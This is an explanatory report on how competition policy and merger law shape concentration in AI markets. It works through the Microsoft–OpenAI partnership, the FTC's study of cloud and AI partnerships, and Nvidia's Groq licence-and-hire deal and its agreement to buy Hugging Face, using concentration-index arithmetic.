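# How policy and institutions push AI toward concentration or diffusion

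## What concentration means in AI and how policy can change it

Concentration in artificial intelligence (AI) means that few organisations control the supply of AI or of an input it needs. Diffusion is the spread of the ability to build, run or use AI across many independent organisations. Governments push in both directions, sometimes at once. For example, a competition authority may block a takeover because it would remove a rival, while an industry ministry in the same country pays one company to build a national model. Here, a lever is any law, rule, budget or purchasing decision that a government can use to change how concentrated AI is.

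People usually worry that concentration lets a few sellers charge more and try less hard. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add the larger worry that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, the firms that control the leading systems would gain political and social power as well as profits. There is also a case for concentration. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, an earlier version of the same study, pointed out that competing developers may rush products out and spend less on safety research, and that training several large models for the same tasks duplicates the cost.

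### The layers of AI supply

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divides the chain of suppliers behind AI into five layers. The bottom layer is computing hardware, chiefly the specialised chips that carry out the calculations. The second is the data centres that house the chips and the cloud services that rent out their capacity. Chips and data centres together are called compute. The third layer is data and the tools for preparing it. The fourth is foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which developers train at great expense on a huge body of material and can then adapt to many tasks. The top layer is applications, such as coding assistants or programs that draft letters for law firms.

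Electricity and skilled staff are among the inputs to this chain whose scarcity could hold competitors back, according to *Artificial intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

AI is more concentrated in some layers of the chain than in others, which a count of firms across the whole chain can hide. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) counts 1,246 firms worth more than $500 million that produce something in one of the five layers, nearly 700 of them in the United States and around 250 in China. But in 2023 the American chip designer Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and three cloud companies had 74 per cent of the world cloud market, according to figures that the OECD cites. The leading model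 developers all bought chips from Nvidia, but they competed hard with one another. Korinek and Vipra compared the top models of the four leading developers in November 2024, using a public ranking in which people choose the better of two answers, and found that the first-placed model had only about a 58 per cent chance of beating the fourth.

An open layer does not protect customers from a closed one beneath it. A chip seller with few rivals can charge every model developer a high price, however fiercely the developers compete with each other. A cloud company that also develops models can give its own team capacity first. Such combinations have become more common. Frost and colleagues found that the largest listed American AI firms were active in an average of two of the five layers in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make frontier models (the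 most capable at a given time), do little business in chips or cloud services. They have secured capacity through partnerships and investment deals, in some cases with companies that develop rival models. Integration may also lower the price customers pay, because one firm that spans two layers adds a single profit margin where two firms would each add their own.

### Why models tend toward few suppliers

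Training a model costs a great deal before anyone has bought anything, while answering one more question afterwards costs little. Korinek and Vipra's account of the market rests on that gap. Write F for the fixed cost of training, q for the quantity sold and c for the cost of producing each unit of output once the model exists. Then

average cost = F/q + c

and the first term shrinks as sales grow. Suppose, as an invented example, that two firms each spend $1 billion training equally good models, and that a unit of output costs either of them $1 to produce.

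| | Larger seller | Smaller seller |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold (q) | 1,000 million | 250 million |
| Training cost per unit (F/q) | $1 | $4 |
| Running cost per unit (c) | $1 | $1 |
| Average cost per unit | $2 | $5 |

If the larger firm charges $3, it earns $1 on each unit, or $1 billion in all. The smaller firm has to match that price to keep its customers, and loses $2 on each unit, or $500 million. Even with a sound product, it needs many more customers, or investors willing to cover its losses until it gets them.

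The same arithmetic limits how many firms a market can support. If N equal firms share total sales of Q at a price p, they cover their costs only while N is no greater than (p − c)Q/F. At a price of $3, with sales of 2,000 million units and a training cost of $1 billion, four firms can break even. If the training cost triples, only one can, unless sales triple too, in which case there is room for four again. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models roughly tripled each year over 15 years. They think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster from here, and how strongly the market tends toward few suppliers depends on which does.

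Other forces also push AI toward concentration. Users tend to stay with the product they know, and their conversations give its developer some extra training data. A developer can also use unreleased models that write good code to build its next model faster than its competitors, which might let a leader pull steadily further ahead. Network effects are weaker than they were for social networks, because a chatbot's user gains little when somebody else joins.

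The argument describes a long-run tendency and sets no date for it. In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek wrote that the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had reached the top three within 17 months. Investors funded much of this entry in the hope of later profits. Developers can also match last year's best model with cheaper and more plentiful chips than they need to surpass this year's, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, lowered the cost of starting further. Korinek and Vipra still kept the argument in their revised version, comparing the market with the early years of online platforms, when long, loss-making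 rivalry ended with one or a few survivors.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities commonly describe the structure of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The definition in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a short explanatory page, is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index approaches zero when a market has many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm holds the whole market. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight.

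In a market of five firms with shares of 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, the squared shares are 900, 900, 400, 100 and 100, so the index is 2,400. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined share of 20 per cent contributes 400 instead of 200, and the index rises to 2,600. In general, a merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, here 2 × 10 × 10 = 200.

The index matters in practice because authorities use it in merger control, the law under which they review, and may block, deals that give one firm control of or influence over another. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued new merger guidelines in 2023. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30 per cent of the market.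 The companies can rebut this presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures exceed the thresholds.

The merger in the example meets the test, although the new firm is only the joint third-largest. It would not have met the test in the 2010 guidelines. Those required the index to exceed 2,500 and rise by more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, and this merger raises it by exactly 200. The 2023 guidelines restored thresholds that the Department of Justice first adopted in 1982. The agencies kept the 2023 guidelines when the second Trump administration began, according to the Global Legal Post, a legal news outlet.

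The hard part of measuring concentration in AI is deciding which firms count as separate. According to an industry estimate reproduced by Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI received 39 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Those three shares contribute 2,470 points to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. If the two are counted as one supplier, the same figures contribute 4,810 points.

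Even a well-drawn concentration index describes a market at only one moment. Two markets with the same index can differ widely in contestability, which is how easily a new or smaller firm can enter and take customers from the leaders. A leader with most of the sales still has to keep its prices down if customers can change supplier quickly and newcomers can rent the computers they need. It faces less pressure to do so if long contracts and proprietary formats make switching difficult. The OECD regards contestability over time as the critical issue for AI, and its measurements suggest that the model layer is quite contestable. The number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks, including reasoning and coding, rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also traced a price-quality frontier, the set of models that offer the highest quality available at a given price,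 with quality measured by a weighted index of standard tests. The number of developers on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a place on it lasts only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

These figures have limits. The OECD acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to obtain, so the 47 developers may include many with few customers. The overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. The price is per token, the fragment of text by which developers bill. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a customer's total bill can rise while the price falls.

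The evidence points toward concentration lower in the supply chain. Besides the 2023 chip and cloud shares, the OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Firms that own their data centres may also cope better than smaller rivals if energy becomes more expensive or credit harder to get. The eight frontier developers therefore compete in a market whose main input comes from a much smaller group.

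### Three ways a lever can act

A government can change what it costs to enter a market, what it costs customers to switch suppliers, or who may own or supply whom.

Entry costs correspond to F in the formula above. Public compute, meaning computing capacity that a government funds or allocates, lowers F for a developer that could not buy the chips itself. Faster electricity connections and laws that let skilled staff join or found a rival also lower F. A government contract raises q, which spreads the training cost over more sales, and helps a newcomer or the leader depending on who wins it. Regulation can raise F. Vipra and Korinek observed that the cost of compliance is largely fixed, so even a rule with a sound purpose can burden a small developer more than a large one.

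Switching costs produce vendor lock-in, which means customers can't easily change suppliers. Governments can reduce it by requiring interoperability (one firm's product must work with another's system) or data portability (customers can take their data with them). Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for the interfaces through which business software calls on a model. A rule requiring these standards would help the smaller seller in the example, whose only problem is a lack of customers. But it wouldn't guarantee that seller more customers, because those who can move freely may all move to the leader.

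Rules on ownership and supply include merger control, limits on exclusive contracts and duties to serve rivals on equal terms. Korinek and Vipra argue that intervening after a deal often works badly in digital markets, because the buyer may have obtained trade secrets before an authority can undo the deal.

A single policy can have conflicting effects. For example, privacy law that restricts data transfers between firms protects users, but it may also strengthen the companies that already have the most data.

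Outcomes are difficult to attribute to any single policy. While the number of language-model developers rose fivefold, chips improved, investors poured in money, more developers published open-weight models and several governments changed their rules. Nobody can observe the same market without one of those changes. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because a merger that a company never proposes leaves no case file. Some deals of 2024 show the problem on a small scale. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each licensed a start-up's technology and hired its leading staff without buying the company. Antitrust authorities took an interest in Microsoft's deal as a possible takeover in disguise, so the wish to avoid merger review may be part of the explanation. Korinek and Vipra also think that rising training costs played an important role, because small developers could no longer keep up. Both explanations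 are consistent with the deals. A change that soon follows a measure and appears only where the measure applies would be better evidence. A company's own statement that it dropped a deal because of a regulator is also useful, although the company has an interest in blaming the regulator.

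## Microsoft and OpenAI: minority stakes under merger law

Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one supplier adds 2,340 points to the concentration index, based on the 2023 spending figures above. But Microsoft has never owned most of OpenAI. It has a minority stake, along with contracts for cloud computing and technology. Competition authorities have had to decide whether the stake and contracts together amount to a merger.

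### How the partnership changed

The fullest public account of the early years is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and more in October 2024. It became OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive supplier of compute. OpenAI had to buy supercomputer capacity from Microsoft, so some of the investment could return to Microsoft as sales. Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks). Each company could sell products based on the technology, and each paid the other a share of the revenue.

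OpenAI's need for compute grew quickly, and in January 2025 the companies loosened the exclusivity. Microsoft now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft chose not to supply. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. That made room for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

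In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. Microsoft then held about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*. Its stake had been 32.5 per cent before the latest funding rounds. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal (Vaithyanathan 2026, *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*).

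The terms loosened again in April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence, which runs to 2032, was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. New OpenAI products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

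By 30 June 2026 Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25 per cent, according to its annual report. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a further share sale in November that could reach $20 billion. The investors' names are not public. If Microsoft bought nothing, a $20 billion sale would reduce a 25 per cent stake only to about 24.6 per cent.

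Microsoft's trade with OpenAI grew while its rights shrank. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that it recorded another $10 billion in the next three months, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue.

### When a minority stake counts as a merger

Merger laws usually apply only if the buyer gains either a certain kind of power over the target or a certain share of it, and the companies do enough business in the country. Under the US Clayton Act, the test is instead the deal's likely effect on competition.

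| Law | Weakest link that can count | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Lasting ability to exercise decisive influence | Companies' turnover, worldwide and in the EU |
| UK | Material influence over the target's policy | Target's UK turnover, or a combined 25 per cent share of supply |
| Germany | 25 per cent of the shares, or less with competitively significant influence | Turnover, or a high deal value and substantial business in Germany |
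| Brazil | 20 per cent of the shares, or 5 per cent between competitors or between supplier and customer | Both groups' revenue in Brazil |
| US | Any shareholding not bought solely for investment | Deal may substantially lessen competition |

Under EU merger law, a small stake can give an investor control if it carries a veto over the target's budget or business plan, while a much larger one may not if other shareholders can outvote the investor. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

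Germany's merger test covers lower levels of influence, but its Federal Cartel Office also concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside merger control, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence over it. Brazil's authority can call in deals below the revenue thresholds for review, and Vaithyanathan reports that it did so for Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with the start-up Inflection. The authority found that Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral fell outside merger review.

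As written, American law has the widest reach. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of "any part" of a company's shares, so the authorities need not prove control, but they must show probable harm to competition. The 2023 merger guidelines list three ways a minority stake might cause such harm: the investor may influence how the target competes, compete less hard itself because it shares the target's profits, or learn the target's secrets.

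### Influence without a change of control

UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, and legal control comes with a controlling shareholding. The CMA can review a deal that takes the buyer from one level to a higher one, but normally only within four months of the deal's completion or of the main facts becoming known.

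Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft told the CMA about its new agreements in February 2023, officials saw no change in the level of influence and again did not investigate. By the time OpenAI mattered to UK competition, the time limit prevented the CMA from reviewing Microsoft's original acquisition of influence. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

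Events in November 2023 suggested that Microsoft might have gained some control over OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and it then offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and the replacement of most of the board. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation on 8 December.

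Its officials read the companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft had influenced those events but not driven them. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Microsoft had no seat on the board. It gained the right to send a non-voting observer in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

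The contracts gave Microsoft more power than its formal voting rights did. Its hold over compute affected OpenAI's ability to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed a collaboration with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, but the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did reach an agreement with Apple, and Microsoft seems not to have objected. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control, but later described the pressure Microsoft could apply through five critical inputs. The CMA removed many details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight each incident deserved.

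The new suppliers mattered because de facto control depends on whether the target can refuse. A developer with only one source of money and chips may have to follow that supplier's wishes, even if its contracts allow it to refuse. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks. Three months later it announced Stargate and the looser compute terms. The CMA treated these as evidence that OpenAI could act against Microsoft's wishes. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not control, so there was no new merger to review.

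Vaithyanathan points out that supplier diversification, usually good for competition, here also kept the deal outside merger law. The logic is sound as far as it goes, since a company with more suppliers is harder to control. But the CMA did not decide whether the remaining influence was harmful, and it said its decision did not rule out competition concerns. Some critics suspected that government pressure on regulators to promote growth had affected the result, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA's published reasons are enough to explain the result, though it acknowledged that no "bright line" separates influence from control.

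### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA's reviews of Anthropic's two big cloud investors ended on different grounds. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership did not qualify for merger review because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. It did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. Two months later it decided that Google had not acquired even material influence over Anthropic. The Amazon decision is weak evidence that Anthropic was independent, because it reflected the small size of Anthropic's UK business at the time.

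The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnerships without having to decide whether they were mergers. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC, and all three cloud companies also developed their own models. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), without taking a position on whether any of the conduct was illegal.

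*FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) quotes the FTC staff's finding that the cloud companies had "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees. Microsoft's regular meetings with OpenAI's managers and its former cloud exclusivity, both described by the CMA, are examples of how such rights can work.

The FTC's report described possible harms but did not find that they had occurred. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) summarised the concern that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing resources and skilled engineers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, also warned in the agency's press release that they could lock developers in and reveal sensitive information. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. His *Concurring and Dissenting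 Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation, growth and productivity.

The pairs that the FTC studied have since begun to overlap. Deutscher reports that Amazon, which already backed Anthropic, joined OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026. Microsoft now also has a stake in Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on it in the quarter to June 2026.

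### What market shares miss

The ordinary concentration index does not change when one competitor buys a minority stake in another, because each keeps its own market share. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified index that accounts for such stakes.

It rests on a standard model in which firms choose how much to sell. A firm that sells less pushes up the price of everything it still sells, so a firm with a larger market share gains more by holding back. In the model, each firm's percentage profit margin is therefore proportional to its share, s. Now suppose that firm 1 buys a fraction b of firm 2 and has no say in how firm 2 is run. A higher price also raises firm 2's profits, and firm 1 receives b of them. Its margin becomes proportional to s₁ + b × s₂. Weighting each firm's margin by its market share and adding up gives

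modified index = s₁(s₁ + b × s₂) + s₂² + … = HHI + b × s₁ × s₂

In a hypothetical market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3,000. If the largest firm buys a passive 25 per cent stake in the second-largest, the modified index rises by 0.25 × 40 × 30 = 300 points. A full merger would add 2,400 points.

If the investor still owns only 25 per cent but can dictate the other firm's policy in its own interest, the added term becomes (b + 1/b) × s₁ × s₂, or 5,100 points, more than twice the effect of a merger. The effect is larger because the investor keeps all of each extra dollar it earns when it makes the other firm compete less, but bears only 25 cents of each dollar that firm loses. A full owner would bear the entire loss.

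Microsoft's position is somewhere between these cases, because the CMA found that it had strong influence over OpenAI but not control. The formula also covers only competitors in the same market, so it leaves out Microsoft's role as a supplier of compute, which was central to the CMA's case. It does not measure how much a cloud company learns about a developer's plans.

### Fewer independent developers, or more?

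Vaithyanathan argues that these arrangements leave fewer truly independent frontier developers, because the same three or four companies offer the fastest access to money and compute. A newcomer's most likely backers are already partners of the firms it wants to compete with. Its cloud supplier may learn about the newcomer's usage and technical plans through billing or board access, and the infrastructure a newcomer chooses while small becomes hard to leave.

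Defenders of the investments reply that the money funded competitors to Google, though this argument is weaker for Anthropic because Google was one of its investors. The CMA accepted that partnerships can give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster. The developers also compete with their backers. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had aimed ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in August 2023, at Microsoft's existing business customers. The OECD's rising count of language-model developers is evidence against a general decline in their number, though the count includes developers that are not at the frontier.

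The stakes' effect on competition depends largely on whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have raised the money from investors that sold no compute. OpenAI found such investors in 2024, after ChatGPT had made it famous, but nobody can know whether it would have found them in 2019. Even its March 2026 round included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The evidence so far shows that leading developers relied for money and compute on companies that competed with them or backed their rivals, but not that the stakes reduced the number of frontier developers.

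One of the CMA's main worries was that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies. The April 2026 agreement removed the contractual barrier to supplying them, without any order from a merger authority. The investigations may have encouraged the change, but OpenAI's need for compute and customers would also explain it.

Some proposals would widen merger law so that authorities could consider several ties together. A stake, a supply contract and access to the board might then count as a merger even if none did alone. Vaithyanathan thinks this would let authorities act before a developer became locked in, but concedes that it could also cover ordinary investment. Other proposals would bar cloud companies from developing foundation models, stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, or extend the EU's platform rules to cloud services.

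A broad test could backfire, as the OpenAI case shows. A rule based only on the size of an investment would cover Thrive Capital, which supplied money but no compute. Even a rule aimed at investors that are also suppliers could delay a venture such as Stargate, which made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. Authorities would need to compare each new tie with those the developer already has. A narrower reform would change the time limit so that an authority could review an old stake once the target's sales became significant. That would have let the CMA examine the influence Microsoft gained in 2019, but investors would not know for years whether a completed deal was safe.

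## Nvidia, Groq and Hugging Face: licences, hiring and acquisitions

A company can get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying any of its shares, by licensing its technology and hiring its founders and leading engineers. The start-up stays in business under new managers. Nvidia made such a licence-and-hire deal, often called an acqui-hire, with the AI chip designer Groq in December 2025. Nine months later, it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. American law requires companies to notify the government before an acquisition like that of Hugging Face, but usually not before a licence-and-hire deal.

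### How the deals avoid review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large purchase of voting shares or assets, and then to wait, normally for 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for more information. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) gives the current filing threshold as $133.9 million. A licence-and-hire deal can be worth many times that and still require no filing.

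| Part of the deal | What the buyer gains | Why it triggers no filing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive licence | Use of the technology | The start-up still owns the technology and can license it to others |
| Job offers to founders and engineers | The people who know how to develop it | An employment contract is neither a share nor an asset |
| Payment to investors | Their agreement to the deal | The buyer receives no voting shares in return |
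| Surviving company | Somebody else to serve the existing customers | Its ownership does not pass to the buyer |

The licence has to be non-exclusive because an exclusive one, which shuts out even the owner, can count as the purchase of an asset. The licence fee may also be a small part of what the buyer pays. According to Snyder, in its 2024 deal with Adept, a start-up that was building AI agents, Amazon paid $25 million for the licence and more than $300 million to Adept's investors. The licence fee alone was below that year's filing threshold of $119.5 million.

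The FTC and the Justice Department can challenge a deal under the Clayton Act even if nobody reported it. But without a filing, they get neither a waiting period before the deal closes nor the companies' documents. Acting early matters more when a deal involves hiring a team than in an ordinary merger, because a court can order a company to sell a subsidiary but cannot order engineers back to their old employer. It is also unsettled whether hiring a team and licensing its technology counts as an acquisition under the Act. The two agencies looked into that question without reaching a conclusion.

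The agencies tried to get more information about the deals that companies must report by introducing a longer filing form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026. An appeals court then refused to suspend that ruling while it considers the case. The longer form would not have helped with licence-and-hire deals, because it did not change which deals companies had to report.

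### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, the work of running a trained model to produce answers. Groq announced a non-exclusive licence for Nvidia to use its inference technology. It said that founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and its cloud service would continue.

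Sources give two prices for Nvidia's deal with Groq. CNBC reported about $20 billion when the companies announced it, and trade articles such as w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq's tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) repeated that figure. Nvidia's annual report gives $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion payable within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The lower figure better reflects what Nvidia paid under the agreement. The difference might be stock for the engineers it hired, which accountants treat as wages, but this is a guess.

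In its accounts, Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion, or about 85 per cent, as goodwill. Goodwill is what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of the assets it can list separately, and it includes the value of a trained team. American accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it has acquired a business. In April 2026 Nvidia (2026) still listed almost $4 billion owed for the licence, under the heading "accrued purchase consideration". These labels do not bind a competition authority, but they are evidence against the idea that Nvidia paid mainly for permission to use technology.

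An ordinary merger between Nvidia and Groq would probably have faced a hard review. If an authority put both companies in one market, with Nvidia at 90 per cent (its share of GPU sales in 2023) and Groq at only 1 per cent, a merger would raise the concentration index by 2 × 90 × 1 = 180 points, enough for the agencies to presume it illegal. Nvidia could dispute that market definition, since Groq's chips are not GPUs and do not train models.

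The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The inquiry became public only in September 2026. Investigators are asking whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia's motive matters because the filing rules require the agencies to disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid filing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

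Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal a "prime example of the American system working as designed", rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. That defends the result but doesn't explain the choice of structure. Nvidia can also argue that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that its engineers are free to work elsewhere. Stanciuc replies that all of this can be true while Groq can no longer compete as it did.

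The reply is persuasive, because another chip designer could license the same technology but would have to develop it without the people who invented it. Nvidia, meanwhile, has put an inference chip called Groq 3 LPX into full production. Customers benefit from the faster production, which Groq might never have managed alone. But a company that already dominated AI chips now also makes the product that might have taken inference customers from it.

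By late October the Groq inquiry was part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials were asking whether Nvidia had offered customers more of its main chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of Reuters reporting. The government could challenge such bundling under monopoly law, whether or not the Groq deal was a merger.

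### The start-ups left behind

In an early example from March 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million to hire most of the staff of Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, and to license its technology. The CMA decided that this was a merger, although Microsoft had bought no shares. It reasoned that Microsoft had taken over the team's collective know-how, and that a team with its know-how could count as a business. It then cleared the deal because it did not expect harm to competition. Brazil's authority, as described earlier, used its discretion to call in the deal for review. Both authorities applied laws written long before such deals became common in AI.

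Inflection's new chief executive said in November 2024 that the company had stopped trying to build next-generation models. In mid-2026 it was still operating and still offered Pi, on less attractive terms. The deal does not fully explain these changes, as Inflection had only modest revenue and was already struggling financially.

Google's two large deals involved stronger companies. In August 2024 it paid about $2.7 billion to license the models of Character.AI, a chatbot company with more than ten million active users, and to hire its founders. The Justice Department investigated the deal under both the Biden and Trump administrations, brought no case and gave no public explanation. In July 2025 Google made a $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools whose annual recurring revenue had grown from about $40 million to more than $100 million in less than a year. OpenAI had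 tried to buy Windsurf outright, which, as Snyder points out, would have required a filing that Google's deal did not. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought what remained of Windsurf within days.

Meta used a variation of this approach in June 2025. It paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The shares carried no votes, so the purchase fell outside the American merger-filing requirement, which covers only voting shares.

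These outcomes vary too much to conclude that the start-up always declines. Inflection stopped trying to build frontier models, while Windsurf's product went to another owner. But none of the start-ups kept the team that had made it a possible competitor, so the number of surviving companies overstates how much competition remains.

### Buying a distribution site

Nvidia announced its agreement to buy Hugging Face on 3 September 2026. The price of $12.93 billion consists of $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in stock to keep employees, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. More than 18 million developers use Hugging Face, which hosts over three million models and half a million datasets. The purchase requires regulatory approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

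According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. The answer depends on how Nvidia could run Hugging Face's site. The companies' combined market share is of little help here because they mostly sell different things.

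An owner of Hugging Face can disadvantage a rival chip without banning it. It can write the sample code for its own chips first, choose default settings that suit them, and take longer to support a competitor's latest design. A model might then run immediately on an Nvidia chip but need a week's work to run on one from AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face also sells AI infrastructure, so Nvidia could steer those customers toward machines that contain its own chips. It could disadvantage rival models through search rankings, recommendations and hosting terms. Usage records could also show Nvidia early on which competing products are becoming more popular.

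This would pay if the extra profit on chips exceeded what the site lost as annoyed users left. Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter was $96.2 billion, so extra chip sales worth even a thousandth of that would bring in $96 million a quarter. Nvidia has less reason to steer users towards particular models, because it can sell chips to run almost any model and a large supply of good open ones creates more customers. It has presented the purchase as support for an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's. Still, it has an interest in some model developers over others. It already backs Reflection AI, which makes open models, and according to Stan it is in talks about buying the company or investing more in it.

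Users could leave Hugging Face, since anyone can copy an open model's files to another site. Moving the community is harder, because developers publish where other developers will look.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to let it work with other companies' chips, clouds and AI products. That would rule out the most blatant kinds of exclusion. But the promise barely covers rankings, default settings or how soon a competitor's new chip gets support, and nobody outside Nvidia can enforce it unless an authority or court makes it binding. Even so, a company's promises can determine the outcome of a case. In 2023 a judge refused to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and Microsoft's ten-year commitments to license *Call of Duty* to rivals were central to the ruling.

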